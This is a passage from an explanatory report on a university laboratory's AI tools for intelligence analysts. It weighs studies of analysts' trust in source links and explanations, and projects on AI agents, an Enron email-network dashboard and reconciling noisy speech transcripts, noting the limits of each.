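| SCADS will develop an AI | SCADS researchers will develop AI tools | 0.95 | Green |
| The AI will predict geopolitical events | The tools will summarize reports on geopolitical events | 0.81 | Purple |
| The predictions will be 90% accurate | The conference lasts eight weeks | 0.20 | Yellow |

The yellow mark flags the invented figure. The purple mark is less helpful, because summarizing reports about events is very different from predicting events, and a busy analyst may take "similar" to mean "close enough".

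Now suppose the source did describe a prediction tool, but gave its accuracy as 60%, not the 90% in the summary. The two sentences would differ only in that number, so their similarity might be 0.97, and the software would mark the false figure green. The question method could catch this error, but only if one of its questions was about accuracy. The answer would then be 60% from the source and 90% from the summary. The 2024 display used only the embedding method.

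The extraction step can lose claims too. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for scientific papers, whose extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in one test collection. A display can't mark a claim in yellow if the extraction step missed it. The Next Wave gives no comparable figure for the laboratory's own check, and no count of the planted errors it would catch.

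### Do explanations lead to justified trust?

The RAG article concludes that explainable AI methods played a "vital role" in building trust. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, studied incidents in which intelligence staff gained or lost trust in an AI tool, and found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that citations significantly increased users' trust in a chatbot's answers, but people can trust a tool more without becoming better at spotting its mistakes.

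Kim and colleagues tested whether such trust is justified. They gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions along with prepared AI answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and source links. Readers can calculate the two kinds of calibration error from the rates at which people agreed with the AI.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
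|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. But when people got both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither. This is a concern for RAG, which typically provides both. Also, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. Answers were correct 60.1% of the time when people opened a source and 49.2% when they didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Analysts have a professional duty to check sources, so they might click more often.

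Martin-Boyle and colleagues ran the closest outside test of the laboratory's approach. They had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written drafts of about 300 words, once with ordinary links to source passages and once with PaperTrail, which matches individual claims to evidence and shows what is unsupported or missing. PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they found it less usable and kept about as much of the draft as they did with ordinary links. This suggests that warnings alone may not change what busy people do. However, the study measured reliance by how many words participants changed, so correcting "90%" to "60%" would barely affect the result, even if it fixed the most serious error in the draft.

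*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports a small study in which 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used a summarization tool to investigate a fictional terrorist threat and write a short report. Analysts who had a more transparent version, with access to the original documents, rated the tool more credible and less risky. Their reports scored 2.82 on average, against 3.33 for the other group. The difference was not significant, and groups of 11 and 12 are too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. In a larger experiment by the same team, 146 airport security officers also trusted a face-matching tool more when it was more transparent, but the transparency did not significantly improve accuracy.

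Showing people how confident an AI is can help if that confidence is accurate. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people guess whether someone earned more than $80,000. The average score was 78.0% without AI, 79.0% with only the AI's suggestion, and 82.5% when people also saw the AI's confidence. They followed wrong suggestions less when the AI was unsure and more when it was overconfident. A green mark on a false statement could mislead an analyst in the same way. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) wrote in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it is still unclear how analysts use this kind of information, and announced an interview study on the question at PNNL.

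Giving people control produced more encouraging results. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) asked experienced professionals to count cars in satellite images and, in a second experiment, errors in a text, with advice from a simulated AI. In the image task, those who received more detailed advice were more accurate. They also said they relied on the AI more, but their answers showed they had not. In the text task, people who could choose how much detail to see were more accurate, whichever level they chose. This supports the SumSifter analyst who wanted to bring up the links only when needed, though counting errors is much simpler than judging an intelligence report.

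## AI agents, speech and email archives, 2025 and 2026

AI agents became the main subject of the laboratory's summer conference in 2026. The research topics announced a year earlier were mostly tools that do a single job. An *AI agent* carries out a task of several steps by choosing its own actions and using tools. A mistake at any step can affect everything after it, whereas a summary with source links gives an analyst one finished text to check.

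### The 2025 programme

In 2025, 17 faculty members from 11 universities and three companies worked with the laboratory's staff on year-long projects funded by the US Department of Defense. University of Maryland College of Information's *The Laboratory for Analytic Science at NC State University* (2025) lists the themes as human-machine teaming, content triage and operationalizing machine learning (getting models out of research and into daily use). The topics included detecting objects in video, supporting technical intelligence, summarizing text and audio, and *edge deployment* (running AI on equipment in the field rather than in a data centre). NC State chooses its collaborators each year from short proposals, according to GW Engineering's *Professor Robert Pless Continues Research with LAS as a 2025 Collaborator* (2025). Pless took part for the second year in a row.

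One of these projects, EvalOps, dealt with a problem that affects most of the laboratory's studies. Models change so quickly that a test of an interface can be out of date before anyone reads it. Lane Harrison, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), planned software and guidelines for testing AI interfaces while developers are still building them. The plan, described in WPI's *Computer Science Professor Lane Harrison to Join 11-school Research Collaboration*, includes experiments, user studies and feedback from intended users. With these, developers could repeat a trial like SumSifter's every time the model changed, though they would still need analysts to take part. The announcement doesn't cover how well EvalOps works.

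By 2026 the laboratory described its ongoing work as human-centered AI, audio and video sensemaking, and operationalizing AI and machine learning, according to NC State's *AI Research for National Security*. The last theme had barely changed. "Human-centered AI" is broader than human-machine teaming, since software can suit its users without sharing a task with them. Content triage is not on the 2026 list, but the laboratory may only have renamed it, since someone still has to decide which recordings an analyst should review.

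### Agents on a classified network

The 27 participants in the 2026 conference came from universities, companies and government, including the NSA, the FBI and the US Air Force. The laboratory's technical staff had worked with people across the intelligence community to write a "problem book" of nine projects, and the number of projects grew to 11 by the end of the eight-week conference. Across the projects, participants studied how agents could help analysts make sense of very large datasets.

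An analyst might ask an agent which companies supplied a drone's engine. The agent could search a collection, read the results, notice a nickname for one firm, search again under that name and draft an answer. If each of ten such steps is right 95% of the time, and the agent never catches its own errors, all ten will be right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Real agents catch some of their mistakes, but an analyst who wants to check the answer still has ten steps to look at, some of which may leave no trace in the final text.

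The organizers also wanted the tools to work on the "high side", the government's classified networks, where limited computing power rules out some otherwise good designs. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. An agent may also call its model dozens of times for a single request. A team that gets good results from a large commercial model therefore has to test again with a model the classified network can run. NC State reports that the laboratory's staff are working with government partners to deploy the new tools, but gives no figures for how the tools perform on government hardware.

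### Missing Accomplice

Emails rarely make explicit who really runs a company, so one conference team built a dashboard, Missing Accomplice, to work out from a company's email archive who reports to whom and who has influence beyond their formal rank. A language model mainly chooses and combines graph queries, which are fixed calculations on a network of people and messages, so the same query on the same data always gives the same result. The team did not have the model draw conclusions directly from reading the emails.

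An invented example shows how the parts fit together:

1. An analyst asks who worked most closely with an executive called Reyes in October.
2. The language model picks a query that counts the emails between Reyes and every other person, and sets the dates.
3. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the names, the counts and the emails behind them.
4. The analyst sees the finding with those emails attached, and reads some of them.
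5. The analyst realizes that two of the addresses belong to the same person and records this. The correction goes into a separate layer that colleagues can review, and the original data stays as it was.

A language model working alone might make up a count or an email. Here the query produces the count, and the analyst can open the records, much as SumSifter's links open the source of a sentence. The bigger risk is that the model picks the wrong query. If it counts only emails addressed directly to Reyes and leaves out those on which Reyes was copied, the answer could be wrong even though every attached record is genuine.

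Analysts can also store working hypotheses in the separate layer, so a colleague can see that "Reyes approved the deal" is one person's guess. If analysts edited the data directly, the same guess could look like a fact to anyone who searched the archive later.

The team ran the whole system on about half a million internal emails from roughly 150 people at Enron, a US company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. They then tried a larger archive of 2.3 million emails from 82,000 addresses. This raised the number of possible pairs from about 11,000 to about 3.4 billion, so a tool that examined every pair would soon become too slow. The larger archive also has an average of only 28 emails per address, which is little evidence about anyone's role. NC State calls the results of the larger test positive without saying whether this means speed, accuracy or both.

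Ashley Anderson, a professor of human-centered design at Virginia Tech who worked on the interface, used the tool to investigate whether an organized group of employees had run Enron's cover-up. Anderson assumed that fraud on this scale requires coordination, and reported that the system found a "tight, highly active inner circle" managing the company's narrative.

The circle may well be real, but it is weak evidence of a cover-up. Senior managers, lawyers and press officers email each other constantly in any large company, especially in a crisis, and managing the company's narrative is part of their job. Suppose such a circle appears in 95% of large companies with an organized cover-up and 90% of those without one. Finding the circle should then raise an analyst's suspicion from 10% to only about 10.5%. This is easy to miss given the premise, because someone who already expects coordination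 will tend to see any close group as the conspirators.

The choice of data could also create part of the pattern, because people whose mailboxes are in the archive will look busier and better connected than colleagues whose mailboxes are not. Enron is also a famous case, so the user probably knew the story in advance and the language model had probably been trained on it.

Researchers could test the tool more rigorously by running the same queries on a company with no known fraud and asking people who don't know which company is which to judge the results. They could also compare the circle at Enron with the people courts later convicted. NC State doesn't report either comparison, or how many of Enron's actual reporting lines the tool recovered.

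Missing Accomplice could still be very useful for triage. Reading the messages among a dozen people takes far less work than reading half a million emails, and one of those messages might show somebody agreeing to hide a loss, which would be much better evidence than the shape of the network.

### Names and numbers in noisy recordings

Background noise and overlapping voices often cause speech recognition to garble names and numbers, which are the words an analyst would search for. A search for a name will miss any transcript that has it wrong. Students at the NC State College of Design had designed screens for people who check such transcripts. A conference project called Playing Telephone in Reverse tried to improve the transcripts.

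The team wrote conversations in several languages and recorded themselves reading them in a noisy restaurant, in a car with the radio on, in strong wind, and with the microphone far from the speakers. They combined the outputs of several models and had another model use extra information about the topic to resolve the differences. The invented example below shows how this might work for a call about Orvane, the shipping firm from the earlier smuggling case.

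| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Model A | "Or vain ships fourteen engines Friday" |
| Model B | "Orvane ships forty engines Friday" |
| Model C | "Orlane ships forty engines Friday" |
| Reconciled, using a report on Orvane | "Orvane ships forty engines Friday" |

A simple vote would settle "forty" but not the name, which each model transcribed differently. The report on Orvane settles the name. But if the caller was talking about another firm called Orlane, the same report would lead the model reconciling the transcripts to write "Orvane" by mistake. An analyst might notice "or vain" and replay the recording, but would have no reason to doubt "Orvane". The reconciled transcript should therefore mark the words on which the models disagreed, although this would not reveal a mistake that every model made.

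The success rate rose from 68% to 80%, a substantial improvement that cut failures by 37.5%, but NC State does not define success. The result is much more valuable to an analyst if success means the share of names and numbers transcribed correctly than if it means the share of all words, because a 100-word call containing five names could then score 80% with all five wrong. The team was also looking for the best way to combine the models. If they chose the winning method and scored it on the same recordings, the 80% probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

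Running three speech models on every recording also takes roughly three times as much computing as running one of similar size, and the reconciling model adds more. On a classified network, an agency might have to save this method for recordings that an analyst has already judged important.

### What stand-in data can test

Most of the academics and company staff at the conference had no security clearance, so they worked on *proxy data*, which is public or invented material that stands in for classified material. They used the Enron emails, millions of complaint calls from New York City neighbourhoods, and a huge collection of manuals for antique vehicles and power tools. Creating or improving artificial datasets was a secondary goal of the conference.

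Outsiders can inspect proxy data, and a scripted conversation comes with a correct transcript, unlike an intercepted call. Proxy data is also good enough for many engineering tests. For example, software that can search 2.3 million public emails can probably search as many secret ones on similar hardware.

Accuracy is less likely to carry over, partly because useful items may be much rarer in real collections. Suppose a triage tool finds 90% of relevant documents and wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant ones. In a test set of 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, it marks 900 correctly and 90 wrongly, so 91% of what the analyst reads is useful. If only ten of the 10,000 are relevant, it marks nine correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only 8% is useful. An analyst who learned to trust the tool on the test set would now trust it far too much, even though its error rates have not changed.

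People also behave differently when they think someone may be listening. Enron's staff mostly used their own names and company accounts, but members of a smuggling network might use nicknames, change phones and keep their leader off email. A graph of their messages could then put a busy assistant at the centre and leave out the person in charge. An intelligence agency may also have only fragments of the traffic. The volunteers in the speech project did read in difficult conditions, but people reading a script rarely interrupt each other or leave things unsaid as friends do.

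Some of the NSA's material has no counterpart in these public collections. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* says the agency collects signals from radar and weapons systems as well as foreign communications. According to Just Security, the agency's database also holds a vast number of Americans' emails and phone calls. Just Security argues that language models add to the privacy risk because they can interpret allusions and combine thousands of documents. A test on Enron's emails cannot show whether an agent would respect the legal limits on searching such material.

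People with clearances could remedy this by repeating the tests on classified data, as some did in the extra week after the 2024 conference. Outsiders would learn a lot if the laboratory published just the change in error rates, though even that might reveal something about the agency's abilities.

### The NSA's plans for AI

The NSA, which sponsors the laboratory, has similar aims. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in Washington that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". He expected analysts to use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. But a faster system could also miss important items more often without anyone noticing.

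In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that AI should improve analysts' abilities rather than replace them, and that the agency wanted access to all models. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* adds that NSA staff give final approval on whether AI systems comply with laws and regulations. This approval does not mean that a person checks every answer a system gives.

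The agency also plans to replace its directorates with five "mission centers" for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, according to unnamed sources in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff in early September and gave the agency 30 days to start the changes. A former official expected the centers to be fully operational by January. Leaders want intelligence to reach the battlefield faster and accept that the pace will "break things". The last reorganization on this scale, about ten years ago, still angers current and former officials, who say it created more bureaucratic confusion.

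Paul Nakasone, who led the agency from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the overhaul probably necessary but said its success would depend on how leaders carried it out. He also said that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately, as Otto reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (2026). Such departures may matter as much to analysts as the new structure. Block and colleagues found that analysts often learn what they need from people they know, and search tools cannot restore those contacts after they leave.

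Neither Matishak nor Otto mentions the laboratory. A center devoted to AI could give the laboratory's prototypes a clearer route into use, or it could build its own tools and need the laboratory's less.
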